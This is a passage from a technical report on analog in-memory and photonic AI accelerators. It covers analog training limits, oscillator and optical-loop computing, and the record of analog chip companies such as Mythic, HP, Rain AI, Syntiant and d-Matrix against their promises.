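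Long texts also take up a lot of chip area, because the design needs half a square millimetre per head for 1,024 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B stores 163,840 numbers per token, so a single conversation of 100,000 tokens would need 62,500 mm², or about 78 very large chips. Leroux and colleagues estimate that 12 stacked layers of smaller cells could shrink the analog part of a head to 0.0031 mm². The same conversation would then need about 390 mm² plus digital control, which is much more practical but still far more area than a GPU needs for one user's cache.

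### Optical attention works better on prompts

The Lightening-Transformer can compute attention because it quickly modulates both numbers in each multiplication, but electronic memory has to supply all of them. If eight of its cores run at 5 billion steps per second and share no inputs, they need 11.5 trillion numbers per second, or about 5.8 terabytes per second at 4 bits each. Putra and colleagues explain that the chip's SRAM should hold the largest set of activations in a layer. A smaller memory would require more reads from outside the chip, and a much larger one would waste power.

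An automated search found designs of up to 26 mm² that used up to 4.8 watts and ran each test model within 6 milliseconds in 4-bit simulations. The test models were BERT and the image model DeiT, each with at most about 340 million weights. Both process a whole text or image in one pass, so many queries share each key once it is encoded in light.

Prompt processing works the same way, but generation doesn't. Each step processes one new token per conversation, so even in Llama 3.1 70B, where eight query heads share each set of keys, a key serves only eight queries per step. By the table above, optics could then save at most 7%.

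### What training asks of a memory cell

Training a layer involves three matrix multiplications, and a crossbar can do two of them with the same stored weights. In the forward pass, activations enter along the rows and results leave along the columns. The backward pass reverses this direction, with errors entering along the columns and results leaving along the rows. The third multiplication determines how much to change each weight, and the chip then has to make those changes.

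Each training update usually changes a weight by a tiny amount. Suppose a cell has 16 levels for weights between −1 and 1, so neighbouring levels are 0.13 apart. If each update is 0.0001, about 1,300 updates in the same direction add up to one level. Digital chips have this problem too, because BF16 numbers near 0.5 are 0.002 to 0.004 apart. They avoid it by keeping a more precise copy of each weight and applying the updates to that copy.

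Analog cells also respond unequally to upward and downward pulses. If an upward pulse adds 1 unit and a downward pulse removes 1.2, a thousand of each lower the weight by 200 units instead of cancelling out. In many devices the step size depends on the conductance, so random pulses push the weight towards the point where upward and downward steps are equal, regardless of the training data. The asymmetry is especially large in phase-change cells, which crystallise gradually but lose much of that crystallisation at once when melted.

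Whether memory cells survive a training run depends on how often the chip writes to them. In a run with 15 trillion tokens and 250,000 steps, one pulse per step would give each cell 250,000 writes. That exceeds the lower endurance estimate for phase-change memory and RRAM (100,000 writes) but is far below the upper estimate (100 million). If the chip instead updates the weights after every token and only one token in a thousand affects a given cell, the cell would receive 15 billion pulses, enough to wear out even RRAM with an endurance of 10 billion writes.

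### Algorithms for analog training

One solution is to keep the precise weight updates outside the array. *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory* (2020) describes an IBM system that does the forward and backward multiplications in phase-change cells and adds up the updates in digital memory. It writes to a cell only when that cell's total exceeds one step. This greatly reduces wear and makes coarse steps acceptable, but the system has to store a digital number for every weight and do the third multiplication in digital logic.

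The IBM system trained a network with about 200,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. It reached 97.73% accuracy, within 0.6 percentage points of the software version. The researchers trained larger networks only in simulation. They estimated that the system was 172 times as energy-efficient as a dedicated digital design using 32-bit arithmetic, but digital training now mostly uses 16 or 8 bits.

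A more ambitious approach also does the third multiplication in the array. The chip sends random pulses along the rows and columns, with more pulses where the activation or error is larger. A cell changes only when a row pulse and a column pulse arrive together, so its average change is proportional to the product of the activation and the error. One operation updates the whole array for an example, but this makes the cells' uneven steps and wear matter much more.

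IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips* describes algorithms that Tayfun Gokmen's team is developing for this approach, to train networks more efficiently than GPUs do. The team's Tiki-Taka algorithm collects updates on a second array, where zero is set at the point where upward and downward steps are the same size, so random pulses cancel out instead of building up a false weight. The chip regularly reads this array and transfers its contents to the main one. Later versions smooth the transfers digitally and estimate the zero point during training, because setting it precisely for every cell is difficult.

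Networks trained on real analog devices remain very small. Another IBM experiment, from 2018, combined hardware and software to train 204,900 weights. A trillion-weight model is about five million times larger, and no experiment has yet tested these methods near that size.

### Training with light

Optical modulators don't wear out in the way memory cells do, and large batches allow each weight to serve many inputs.

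Stanford researchers showed in 2023 how to measure the training signal inside an interferometer mesh. They sent light forwards through the circuit, then the errors backwards, then a combination of both. Subtracting the first two brightness readings at a phase shifter from the third isolates the interference between the two waves, which indicates how to adjust the phase. Their chip had four inputs. The MIT chip that performs all steps of a network optically was also trained on the hardware, with 132 adjustable parameters.

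In 2024, a group that included the French company LightOn trained much larger models partly with light: Transformers with more than a billion weights. Their method computes a training signal for each layer by multiplying the final error by a fixed random matrix, which they did by scattering light in a disordered material. Digital hardware stored the weights and ran the model forwards. The experiment shows that optics can help train a large network, but only with an unusual algorithm that generally produces worse language models than standard training.

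Limited precision is the main obstacle to standard training. Photonic processors reach 6 effective bits in practice. At that precision, the core that Morison and colleagues modelled is about a sixteenth as efficient as the B200 using 8-bit numbers.

### Which work each machine could do

| Work | Analog in-memory computing | Photonic computing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt processing | Possible, but GPUs already share each weight among many tokens | Best fit, if efficiency improves |
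| Token generation, fixed weights | Best fit, if the whole model fits | Poor fit with small batches or many experts |
| Token generation, attention | Gain cells, still only simulated | Poor fit, since few queries share each key |
| Pretraining | Poor fit because of precision and wear | Enough reuse, but too little precision |
| Reinforcement learning | Could generate the text, with updates kept digital | Same limits as generation and pretraining |

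In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the good ones. Rewriting HERMES's cells after every adjustment would wear out the weakest after about 3,300 adjustments. The digital LoRA matrices that Li and colleagues tested would avoid this, because only those small matrices need to change. However, noise could make the analog model's answers differ from those of the digital model that the algorithm is trying to improve, so training would have to correct for the mismatch.

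Large mixture-of-experts models are the best target for analog memory, but they still need digital hardware for attention. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate a 12-fold gain in tokens per joule from combining the two, assuming that the analog hardware can hold all the experts.

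## Models designed around the physics of the machine

Most of the machines described so far run models developed for digital chips. Much of their extra circuitry and retraining exists to make an analog device behave like a digital one. Some researchers instead take a physical system that changes over time by itself, such as a network of oscillating circuits, and train its settings until its natural behaviour produces a useful answer. The system needs converters only when it starts and when it finishes.

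*Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026), co-written by Sara Achour of Stanford, explains the drawback. Developers can add layers to a neural network until it approximates almost any function, but device physics fixes the equation that a circuit obeys, so training can change only the numbers in that equation.

### Coupled oscillators

An oscillator repeats a cycle, as a metronome does, and its phase is an angle that gives its position in the cycle. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) gives the example of two metronomes on one table, which affect each other through the surface and end up ticking either in step or in opposition. The usual description is the Kuramoto model:

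dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j K_ij · sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Here θ_i is the phase of oscillator i, ω_i is its natural frequency, and K_ij is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it.

Suppose two oscillators pull on each other with equal strength K. If they have the same natural frequency, a positive K brings them into step and a negative K pushes them 180° apart. If their frequencies differ by K, they settle 30° apart, because the combined pull, 2K × sin 30°, exactly cancels the difference. If the frequencies differ by more than 2K, the coupling is too weak for them to settle at a fixed phase difference. In a large network, the couplings determine which patterns of phases can form.

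*Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) points out that the same equation describes microwave circuits, superconducting junctions, chemical reactions and neurons. Researchers can therefore develop a model before choosing a device. But the equation leaves out everything particular to the device, including its faults.

### How Un-0 makes an image

Unconventional AI, a start-up that Achour co-founded, released the image generator Un-0 in June 2026. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* describes how it draws, for example, a volcano:

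1. The oscillators in a large pool start at random phases.
2. A smaller group starts in a pattern of phases that represents volcanoes.
3. The small group pulls on the pool through one-way couplings, and the oscillators in the pool pull on each other.
4. After a fixed time, the program records the phases.
5. A decoder converts the phases into coloured pixels.

Training sets the coupling strengths and natural frequencies, much as it sets the weights of an ordinary network. The standard method for training image generators prescribes the whole path from noise to image, usually a straight line, and Wang and Achour found that simulated oscillators couldn't follow such paths. When training their own, smaller image generator, they judged only the final state, using a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. In tests on simple patterns of points, they also improved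 the fit by switching the couplings between several settings during the run and by adding hidden oscillators, which don't appear in the output.

The table gives Un-0's results. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The number of couplings is based on the assumption that each pair of oscillators has a separate coupling strength in each direction.

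| Images | Oscillators | Couplings | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 1,024 | 1 million | 11.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 4,096 | 17 million | 8.76 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 6,656 | 44 million | 8.41 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 16,384 | 268 million | 6.74 |

All of these oscillators were simulated on conventional hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026) also makes clear that no oscillator chip ran the model.

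Unconventional AI says that Un-0 matches the quality leading image generators had when they were first published, but concedes that conventional models are still better and use their parameters more efficiently. Wizwand's *Image Generation on ImageNet 64x64 (train)*, a list of published results, supports the concession. In an entry from 2022, the diffusion model ADM has an FID of 2.07 with 296 million parameters. Un-0, released four years later, has roughly as many parameters and three times the FID. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* calls the results comparable to state-of-the-art diffusion models, a much stronger claim than the company's own.

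### A thousand times less energy?

Unconventional AI aims to run AI on about a thousandth of the energy today's machines need. The company says Un-0 "validates" the idea that physical hardware can run modern AI more efficiently, but a simulation can't show how much energy a physical device would use.

The argument about conversions is sound. At the 3.17 pJ per conversion that Tomich and colleagues assumed for photonic chips, reading 16,384 phases once would take 0.05 microjoules, which is negligible. But for the whole system to improve 1,000-fold, everything other than the oscillators, including the decoder, can use no more than 0.1% of the energy of the digital system it replaces.

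Wiring the oscillators together is harder. In the largest Un-0, each oscillator is coupled to 16,383 others. Wang and Achour calculate how chip area and power grow with the number and precision of the connections, and conclude that a practical chip needs sparse wiring and couplings of only a few bits. Their design arranges the oscillators in a grid, connects only neighbours and uses 4-bit couplings. They estimate that it would use 23 microjoules per image, about a hundredth of what their digital baselines use. Its FID is 27.6 on handwritten digits and 80.8 on small pictures of clothing. These scores are three to four times better than those of earlier generators that analog hardware could run, but far from Un-0's quality on harder images. So the low energy estimate is for a sparse model, not for the densely connected one that makes good images.

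A GPU can compute all the sines in the Kuramoto model with two matrix-vector multiplications, because sin(θ_j − θ_i) = sin θ_j cos θ_i − cos θ_j sin θ_i. One time step of the largest Un-0 then takes about 1.1 billion operations. Wizwand lists 110 billion for one pass of ADM, and diffusion models typically need dozens of passes per image. Depending on the number of time steps and the size of the decoder, Un-0 may need less arithmetic than ADM even on an ordinary GPU. In that case, part of the energy saving would come from using a less accurate model that needs less arithmetic, and that part would not require a new chip.

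Large arrays of physical oscillators already exist. *Scientists synchronize 105,000 nano-oscillators in just 45 nanoseconds* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on one more than six times the size of Un-0's largest pool. The speed is encouraging, but synchronizing oscillators is much easier than giving each pair its own trained coupling.

A chip would also have to switch quickly between kinds of image. *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) notes that if each class has its own couplings, as in Un-0's one-way connections, the operator has to reprogram them every time the class changes. The paper proposes fixed couplings plus one adjustable bias per oscillator, which pulls the oscillator towards or away from a reference phase. If the couplings are also equal in both directions, the network always moves towards lower values of an energy function, so it can't cycle forever. According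 to The Next Web, Unconventional AI plans to publish chip schematics and eventually sell inference on its own hardware, but the company has given no date for a commercial chip.

### Microsoft's analog optical computer

Microsoft has built a tiny physical machine on a similar principle. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of optics and analog electronics that repeats a calculation until the result stops changing. The brightness of 16 microLEDs represents 16 variables. Their light passes through panels of adjustable pixels that hold the weights, and 16 photodetectors add up the products. Analog circuits then apply a nonlinear function, add the input and set the microLEDs for the next round. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the machine converts the result to digital form only after the last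 one.

For neural networks, each round computes

s_new = α·s + β·W·tanh(s) + b + x

where s is the list of variables, W holds the weights, b is a trained constant, x comes from the input, and α and β are scaling factors. The answer is the fixed point, the value of s that the formula leaves unchanged.

A simpler formula shows why Kalinin and colleagues expect this to resist noise. With s_new = 0.5·s + 1, a value that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and eventually 2. If noise pushes it up to 2.4, the next rounds bring it back to 2.2 and then 2.1. However, the loop can't correct a wrong weight. If the weight is 0.55 instead of 0.5, the value settles at 2.22 instead of 2. A loop like this would help much less in phase-change chips, where most of the noise comes from writing the weights. Microsoft's machine avoids the problem by setting its weights to 9-bit precision.

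Kalinin and colleagues trained the networks digitally on a simulation of the machine and then transferred the weights to it. The machine holds 256 weights at a time, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks in turn. On standard image sets of handwritten digits and clothing, the 256-weight version gave the same label as the simulation for 99.8% of images and was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network of the same size. But the analog machine holds only about 2% of this network's weights. A digital layer with 12,544 weights first reduces the 784 pixels of each image to 16 numbers, and another digital layer with 160 weights produces the label.

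The network settles in about nine rounds, or 180 nanoseconds. The machine then samples the result for 6.4 microseconds, about 35 times as long, to reduce noise. It also reproduced two smooth curves, a harder test for analog hardware because small errors show up directly in the output. Kalinin and colleagues had to average up to 11 runs to do this.

The same loop can solve optimisation problems, and there it did well:

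- It reconstructed one line of a 32 by 32 test image for medical scanners with 37.5% of the measurements missing.
- It found the best way to settle a simulated batch of 46 financial transactions between 37 parties.
- It solved every one of several smaller settlement problems based on real data, on which quantum hardware had succeeded 40 to 60% of the time.

The most impressive optimisation results come from the digital simulation rather than the machine. They include solving a brain-scan problem with more than 200,000 variables and finding new best solutions to two benchmark problems.

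Kalinin and colleagues project the performance of a machine with 100 million weights in 25 modules, running at 2 gigahertz on 800 watts. It would perform 400,000 trillion operations per second, about 16 million times as many as the prototype. Its efficiency would be 500 TOPS/W at 8 bits, over 100 times that of a GPU.

Even if the projection is right, the advantage for AI may be smaller. A network that needs nine rounds does nine times the arithmetic of one that uses its weights once. If an ordinary network of the same size gave equally good answers, the effective figure would be about 56 TOPS/W, or 12 times the GPU's. Kalinin and colleagues point to language models with billions of weights that reason better when they repeat layers, but their machine hasn't run one. They expect a machine with 2 billion weights to need up to 1,000 modules. At that ratio, a trillion weights would need up to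 about 500,000.

### Q.ANT's Fourier transform

The German company Q.ANT replaces only the language model's attention step, using a Fourier transform, and leaves the rest to a GPU. Like attention, a Fourier transform combines all the tokens, but its weights don't depend on the text. For four tokens with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, one output is the plain sum, 10, and another is the alternating sum, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 = −2. Light can perform such transforms naturally, as when a lens focuses a pattern.

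According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, a company release of November 2026, Q.ANT connected its new photonic processor to an AMD GPU and ran a large language model in which optical Fourier transforms replaced an attention layer. The release doesn't name the model, give figures for its accuracy, speed or energy use, or compare it with the same model running on the GPU alone.

That comparison is essential because digital chips are already good at Fourier transforms. For 1,024 tokens, each number in a token's vector requires about 5,000 complex multiplications with the fast Fourier transform, compared with about a million MACs to compute attention scores. Most of the saving therefore comes from giving up attention, which a GPU could do without optics. The drawback is that fixed weights can't adapt to the content of the text. Generating text is also harder, because a full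 Fourier transform mixes later tokens into the results for earlier ones. Each new token changes every output, whereas a KV cache lets the model reuse its earlier work.

### Chips that draw random samples

Probabilistic chips, also called thermodynamic computers, make use of noise. They are built from circuits that flip randomly between 0 and 1, with odds that depend on the signals from neighbouring circuits. Under one common rule, a circuit gives a 1 half the time when its input is 0 and 73% of the time when its input is 1. A network of these circuits produces random samples from a distribution set by training, which is also what an image generator has to do. Unconventional AI names this as a related approach to its own, and *Investing in Unconventional*, by a16z, one of the company's investors, lists it as a direction the company could take.

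### Competing with transformers

A chip that multiplies matrices can run existing models, with some loss of accuracy. Oscillator networks and Microsoft's loop can't run a finished transformer, so a developer would have to train a new model for them. That training takes place in a digital simulation, so the hardware saves no energy during it. Kalinin and colleagues' simulation runs about nine times slower than an equivalent ordinary network. The diffusion language models on flash arrays are a less radical change, since they still consist of ordinary layers, and they have already reached 8 billion weights.

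The simulation also has to match the finished hardware. *Model-free optical processors using in situ reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization* describes this requirement as an inherent limitation of the usual way to train physical networks. Microsoft's close match is a good sign, but it involved only 16 variables, and nobody has yet tested the match for Un-0.

Unconventional AI's best argument is that today's leading image generators also started out with mediocre results and improved quickly. But their developers could already buy the GPUs they needed and were free to change any part of the network. An oscillator model has to catch up with transformers, which keep improving, while limited to a fixed equation and a chip that doesn't exist yet. a16z acknowledges that analog computers have had trouble scaling in the past, and argues that only a very large gain in performance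 would get a new machine adopted alongside Nvidia's hardware and software. A 1,000-fold saving might well be enough, even for a somewhat worse model, but a 12-fold saving probably wouldn't be if the model also had to be retrained from scratch and gave worse answers.

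## Analog chip firms: what was promised and what was delivered

Unconventional AI is entering a business that Intel tried to start in 1989, when it announced the ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network), a chip with 64 neurons and 10,240 weights. The chip stored its weights in cells similar to those in today's analog flash chips. According to the Computer History Museum, neural networks had almost no practical uses at the time, because computers were too slow and researchers didn't understand the networks well enough to apply them at scale. At least one military project tried to build a missile seeker around the chip. The columnist John Dvorak wrote that nobody at Intel knew what to make of it.

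Speed and energy use were not the problem with early analog chips. *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) describes a Bell Labs chip that processed over 100 billion connections per second on less than 0.8 watts. If each connection counts as one MAC (two operations), that is more than 0.25 TOPS/W, though with one-bit weights. IBM's phase-change chip reached 0.6 TOPS/W on a layer of its image classifier more than 30 years later.

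Intel's next neural chip, the Ni1000, was all digital. Tech Monitor reported that it had 1,024 neurons and a standard bus interface, and that a personal computer with one could recognise thousands of characters per second instead of 10 to 100. *A Neural-Network Audio Synthesizer*, a 1993 paper by Thorson, Warthman and Mark Holler, Intel's manager for neural-network products, predicted that within a decade there would probably be more neural networks in hardware than in software.

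That didn't happen with digital neural chips either. The computer architecture group SIGARCH lists many of them, from companies such as Siemens, Philips and IBM. Ordinary processors became faster every year and could run any new kind of network as a program, while a special chip was limited to the networks its designers had planned for. When neural networks found large markets in the 2010s, digital chips had two more decades of development behind them.

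### Hewlett-Packard's memristors

Hewlett-Packard wanted memristors mainly for storing data rather than multiplying, but its cells were a form of the RRAM that analog chips now use. In August 2010, HP and the South Korean memory maker Hynix announced that they would develop memristor chips together. Communications of the ACM reported that the companies expected to have the chips on the market in about three years.

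HP's Stan Williams later gave the summer of 2013 as the launch date for memristors, then withdrew that date too, although he considered the research essentially complete. He said in eeNews Europe's *HP, Hynix delay memristor debut* that the launch depended on the market because memristors would take sales from Hynix's own flash memory.

The chips still hadn't arrived in June 2014, when HP announced The Machine, a planned computer with memristors at its core and one enormous pool of memory (AIwire, 2014). A year later, HP switched the design to ordinary DRAM. Its chief technology officer conceded that the company had tied the project too closely to the memristor, according to Engadget's *HP abandons futuristic tech for its futuristic supercomputer* (2015).

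In November 2016, HP's successor, HPE, showed a working prototype and gave up plans to sell The Machine as a product. HPE said that SK Hynix (formerly Hynix) had spent most of its investment budget on conventional memory, according to The Register's *RIP HPE's The Machine product, 2014-2016* (2016). HP therefore depended on a partner that had little money for memristors and whose conventional memory business they threatened.

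### Mythic's first chips

Mythic, an American company founded in 2012, computes with flash cells. It first planned a chip with 50 million weights and later one with up to 120 million, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Analog AI Startup Mythic To Compute And Scale In Flash*. In November 2020 it unveiled its first chip, the M1108, and promised that it would use as little as a tenth of the power of competing products (Electronic Design, *Startup Rolls Out Analog Compute-in-Memory Chip for AI*, 2020). In May 2021, potential customers were testing samples, but Mythic had reported no sales revenue and named no customers (EnterpriseAI, 2021).

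The later M1076 holds up to 80 million weights. Mythic's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2022) gives its peak speed as 25 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and its power as 3 to 4 watts on typical complex models. If the chip could reach its peak speed at that power, it would perform 6 to 8 TOPS per watt, compared with Nvidia's rating of 4.5 for the B200. This would be impressive for a chip made with 40-nanometre technology, but the power figure is for typical use and the speed is a maximum. Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of either figure.

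Mythic ran out of cash in November 2022, after raising $165.2 million. Its vice-president of engineering wrote that the company "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue" (Manners, 2022, *Mythic strapped for cash*). Investors provided another $13 million in March 2023, and Mythic said that its next chips, the M2000 series, would near production in 2024. The company's current product list does not include the M2000 series. It offers the M1 and lists a processor called the Vanguard M2 for 2027.

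### Mythic's second attempt

In June 2024, Mythic appointed Taner Ozcelik, the founder of Nvidia's automotive business, as chief executive. In December 2025 it announced $125 million in funding from investors including Honda and Lockheed Martin, and said it had completely rebuilt its architecture and software. Mythic (2025) claims an efficiency of 120 TOPS/W, 100 times that of the best GPUs. It also cites internal benchmarks showing up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt on language models with a trillion weights.

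Mythic's 120 TOPS/W probably describes the compute core alone. It works out to 17 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate (MAC), the same energy Mythic gives for a single MAC, which would leave nothing for memory, control or communication. EnCharge's card has about a sixth of the efficiency that its chief executive cites for analog arrays. If Mythic's efficiency fell by the same factor from array to full system, its chips would reach about 19 TOPS/W, roughly four times the B200's 8-bit rating.

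Mythic also says its MAC is 1,000 times more efficient than a GPU's. That would mean a GPU uses 17 pJ per MAC, but the B200's 8-bit rating works out to about 0.44 pJ. GPUs do use much more than 17 pJ per MAC when they fetch every weight from memory for a single user, so Mythic could have a very large advantage on that task if the whole model fit in its arrays. The company describes systems that scale to 1,024 chiplets (small chips that share a package) or more. For 1,024 chiplets to hold a model with a trillion weights, each would need to store almost a billion, 12 times as many as the M1076.

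In January 2026, Mythic bought Videantis, a German designer of digital processors. The sale closed after German authorities approved the foreign investment, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), the law firm that advised Mythic. For *Mythic and Videantis*, Harold (2026) interviewed the heads of both companies in November about what he called their partnership. Ozcelik said that the analog arrays can only multiply matrices, which he put at 95% of the problem, and that Mythic needed an efficient digital processor for the rest.

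If all operations use the same energy on a GPU, a chip that used no energy for 95% of them would improve the total only 20-fold. To deliver a promised 100-fold gain, a company would also have to make the digital part, which handles the remaining 5%, at least five times as efficient as a GPU.

Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* claims that Honda and the US Department of Defense have validated its technology, but gives no test results. Honda isn't neutral, because it has invested in Mythic and is developing a chip with it. Mythic also advertises silicon in 30 million vehicles, but those vehicles use a digital rear-view camera design that a large chipmaker manufactured under licence from Videantis. The closest thing to an outside assessment is a German study that, according to Mythic, gave its development software the highest maturity rating among in-memory processors, though a software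 rating is weak evidence of the chips' speed or power.

### EnCharge, TetraMem and Rain AI

EnCharge announced the EN100 card in May 2025. As of 12 November 2026, Peddie had found no published price, shipment figures, customer names or release date. EnCharge has filled one early-access programme and announced a second, so some developers may have the card, but Peddie considers that it hasn't reached volume sales. EnCharge claims up to 20 times better performance per watt than competitors but doesn't name the task. It has raised more than $144 million and has announced no funding since February 2025.

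TetraMem's previous chip, the 22-nanometre MLX200, worked as intended in tests of finished chips. The 12-nanometre MLX300 only went to the factory in October 2026, so the efficiency Peddie reports for it is still a target. The MLX300 also has a digital vector processor for work that doesn't suit its RRAM arrays.

Rain AI, founded in 2017, worked on computing close to a chip's memory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invested in 2018, and in 2019 OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips. In 2023, Rain told investors it could ship its first chips as early as the following October, according to DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI promised to buy $51m chips from Sam Altman-backed neuromorphic chip company*. Pulse 2.0's *Rain AI* later gave 2025 as the date for Rain's first customer-ready chip.

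That year, a planned $150 million funding round collapsed and Rain sought a $3 million loan to keep operating (AIM Research's *Rain AI’s Neuromorphic Vision Hits Financial Hurdles*). The Information reports that the company failed to find a buyer and nearly shut down, and that almost all its employees left. OpenAI bought some of Rain's patents but never any chips, because the letter wasn't binding and depended on a successful pilot.

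### Companies that gave up analog arithmetic

Syntiant, which makes chips for battery-powered devices, started out with analog flash. Guess quotes its chief executive, Kurt Busch, as saying that analog networks were more than 50 times as efficient as conventional digital designs. In August 2019 its chief technology officer was still presenting the method's possibilities (Holleman 2019, *Flash-Based Analog Neural Networks*).

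Syntiant switched to digital arithmetic the same year. In *CEO interview*, Busch told Clarke that distinguishing 256 levels in a flash cell designed for two was hard, and that the biggest problem was the cells' sensitivity to temperature. Syntiant now places digital logic next to the memory and has shipped tens of millions of processors.

The flash cells Mythic has chosen for its next chips also need to distinguish up to 256 levels, but unlike Syntiant's, they were designed to do so. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* promises ten years of data retention at operating temperature, which may address part of Busch's objection.

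d-Matrix builds accelerators for data centres and gave up analog arithmetic in two steps. Its chief executive, Sid Sheth, explains in Cerebral Valley's *Forget GPUs, d-Matrix uses DIMC to win AI Inference* that the company first considered flash and RRAM, but operators of very large data centres worried about accuracy. It then built an SRAM chip that multiplied digitally and added the products in analog. Customers had the same concern about the analog sums, so d-Matrix replaced them with digital adders.

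Sheth (2024), in *Transforming AI*, gives a second reason. The analog design needed a converter on every column, and fitting them in was so difficult that it wasn't worth the effort. The company had run into the conversion problem described earlier while trying to build a product.

d-Matrix planned to release its first digital card, Corsair, by the end of 2024 (Joshi, in *D-Matrix Samples AI Chiplet*) and launched it that November. The card's 9,600 trillion operations per second at 600 watts correspond to 16 TOPS/W, against 24 for EnCharge's EN100, though the number formats may differ. Freund (2024), in *d-Matrix Emerges From Stealth With Strong AI Performance And Efficiency*, reports that one rack can generate 30,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Digital in-memory chips have a capacity problem too. Each card has only 2 gigabytes of SRAM, so holding that model's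 weights at 8 bits takes 35 cards.

Axelera, a Dutch company, presented a test chip called DIANA that combined analog and digital cores. eeNews Europe's *Axelera shows DIANA analog in-memory computing chip* gives the efficiency of its analog array as 600 TOPS/W. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the two cores together reached 14.4 TOPS/W. That is about 1/42 of the figure for the array alone, but seven times what the digital core achieved on the same network.

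Despite that advantage, Axelera made its first product, Metis, entirely digital. Verhoef (2024), in *How Axelera AI Uses Digital Compute-in-Memory*, argues that digital arrays are immune to analog noise, sum at full precision and can run existing models without retraining. TechInsights' *Axelera Offers 210 TOPS For The Edge* adds that the design is easier to manufacture and to move to newer processes. Metis is rated at 15 TOPS/W, about what DIANA achieved with its analog core on a real network. The prices Verhoef lists start at $159.

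### Promises and deliveries

| Company | Claim and date | What it delivered | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP | 2010: memristor memory in about three years | A prototype computer, but no memristor product | Gave up plans to sell The Machine in 2016 |
| Mythic | 2020: up to 10 times lower power | M1108 samples, then the M1076 | M1 on offer |
| Mythic | 2023: M2000 near production in 2024 | No M2000 on its current product list | Vanguard M2 dated 2027 |
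| EnCharge | May 2025: EN100 with 200 trillion operations per second | Early access, no published shipments | Not yet in volume sales, November 2026 |
| TetraMem | October 2026: MLX300 with 50 to 80 TOPS/W | Validated 22 nm predecessor | MLX300 at the factory |
| Rain AI | 2023: first chips possible the following October | No chips sold to OpenAI | All but closed |
| Syntiant | Before 2019: analog over 50 times as efficient | Tens of millions of processors, after moving to digital | Digital chips and software |
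| d-Matrix | Digital Corsair card by the end of 2024 | Launched in November 2024 | Digital only |
| Axelera | Digital Metis chip in production by mid-2024 | Deliveries from September 2023 | More than 25 customers (Eleftheriou, in *Beyond the Edge*) |

The digital companies have the better record, and d-Matrix is the only one in the table that has launched a card for large language models in data centres. But companies that choose a proven technology should meet their dates more easily, so the table can't show that analog chips will never work.

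### Why the analog companies struggled

Lack of funding is the best-documented cause. Mythic and Rain ran short of money before they had significant sales, and HP's partner preferred to invest in conventional memory. But investors often withdraw because a product isn't selling, so lack of funding doesn't explain why customers didn't buy.

d-Matrix's experience suggests that accuracy held analog chips back in data centres. Sheth sells an alternative, so he has an interest in stressing the weaknesses of analog chips, but his company had already built the analog version and gave it up at considerable cost. The language-model simulations described earlier also suggest that his customers were right to worry about accuracy, at least in long answers. Syntiant, in a completely different market, also had trouble with unstable analog cells.

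Software is a problem for digital in-memory chips as well. Khan and colleagues saw no clear winner in the field in 2023 and consider the lack of a software ecosystem perhaps its main obstacle. Ozcelik has made software a priority at Mythic because customers can already use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. At Syntiant, about three quarters of the employees work on software, and licensing it accounts for about half of the business.

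Progress in digital chips reduced the advantage that analog companies could offer. Mythic promised a tenfold power saving in 2020. By 2024, Axelera was selling a digital chip rated at 15 TOPS/W, about twice what the specifications of Mythic's M1076 imply. Both chips were aimed at some of the same uses, such as surveillance cameras and industrial inspection. Analog companies also tend to use older manufacturing processes, which makes it harder for them to keep up.

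The choice of market seems to have mattered as much as the technology. Intel had a working chip but almost no one to sell it to. Syntiant found buyers by focusing on devices that listen all the time, and has deliberately stayed in that niche. Rain named drones, virtual-reality headsets, smartphones, robots and wearables as uses before it had a chip ready for customers. Mythic now wants to serve data centres, cars, robots and defence, and its next processor isn't due until 2027.

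### Where analog chips fit today

Analog arithmetic has found its most natural market in small devices that must stay on for months with a tiny battery. Aspinity's chip processes sound in analog form and wakes the digital electronics only when it detects something relevant. The chip uses less than 40 microwatts for common tasks, according to TechInsights' *Aspinity Tackles Analog Variability*. The paper also lists Amazon as an investor in Aspinity.

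Ambient Scientific's GPX-10 listens for voice commands on 80 microwatts. TechInsights' *Ambient Scientific* estimates that it performs 0.3 billion operations per second at that power, or 3.75 TOPS/W. That is slightly less than Nvidia's rating for the B200, so buyers gain little in energy per operation. They need a chip that does a very small job on almost no power, and a data-centre GPU draws far more than 80 microwatts even when idle.

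Digital chips compete in this market too. Syntiant's first product line, which Amazon approved for use with its voice assistant, recognised a wake word on 140 microwatts in 2019. The networks used in this market are small enough to fit on one chip, and an occasional error usually means only that a device wakes up unnecessarily or someone has to repeat a command.

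## Photonic computing firms and the turn to optical links

Optical processors need a laser that stays on, so they don't suit the battery-powered devices that gave analog chips a market. Their makers have aimed at large computers instead. Most companies that started out building optical processors now make their money, or hope to, from optical links that carry data between other companies' chips.

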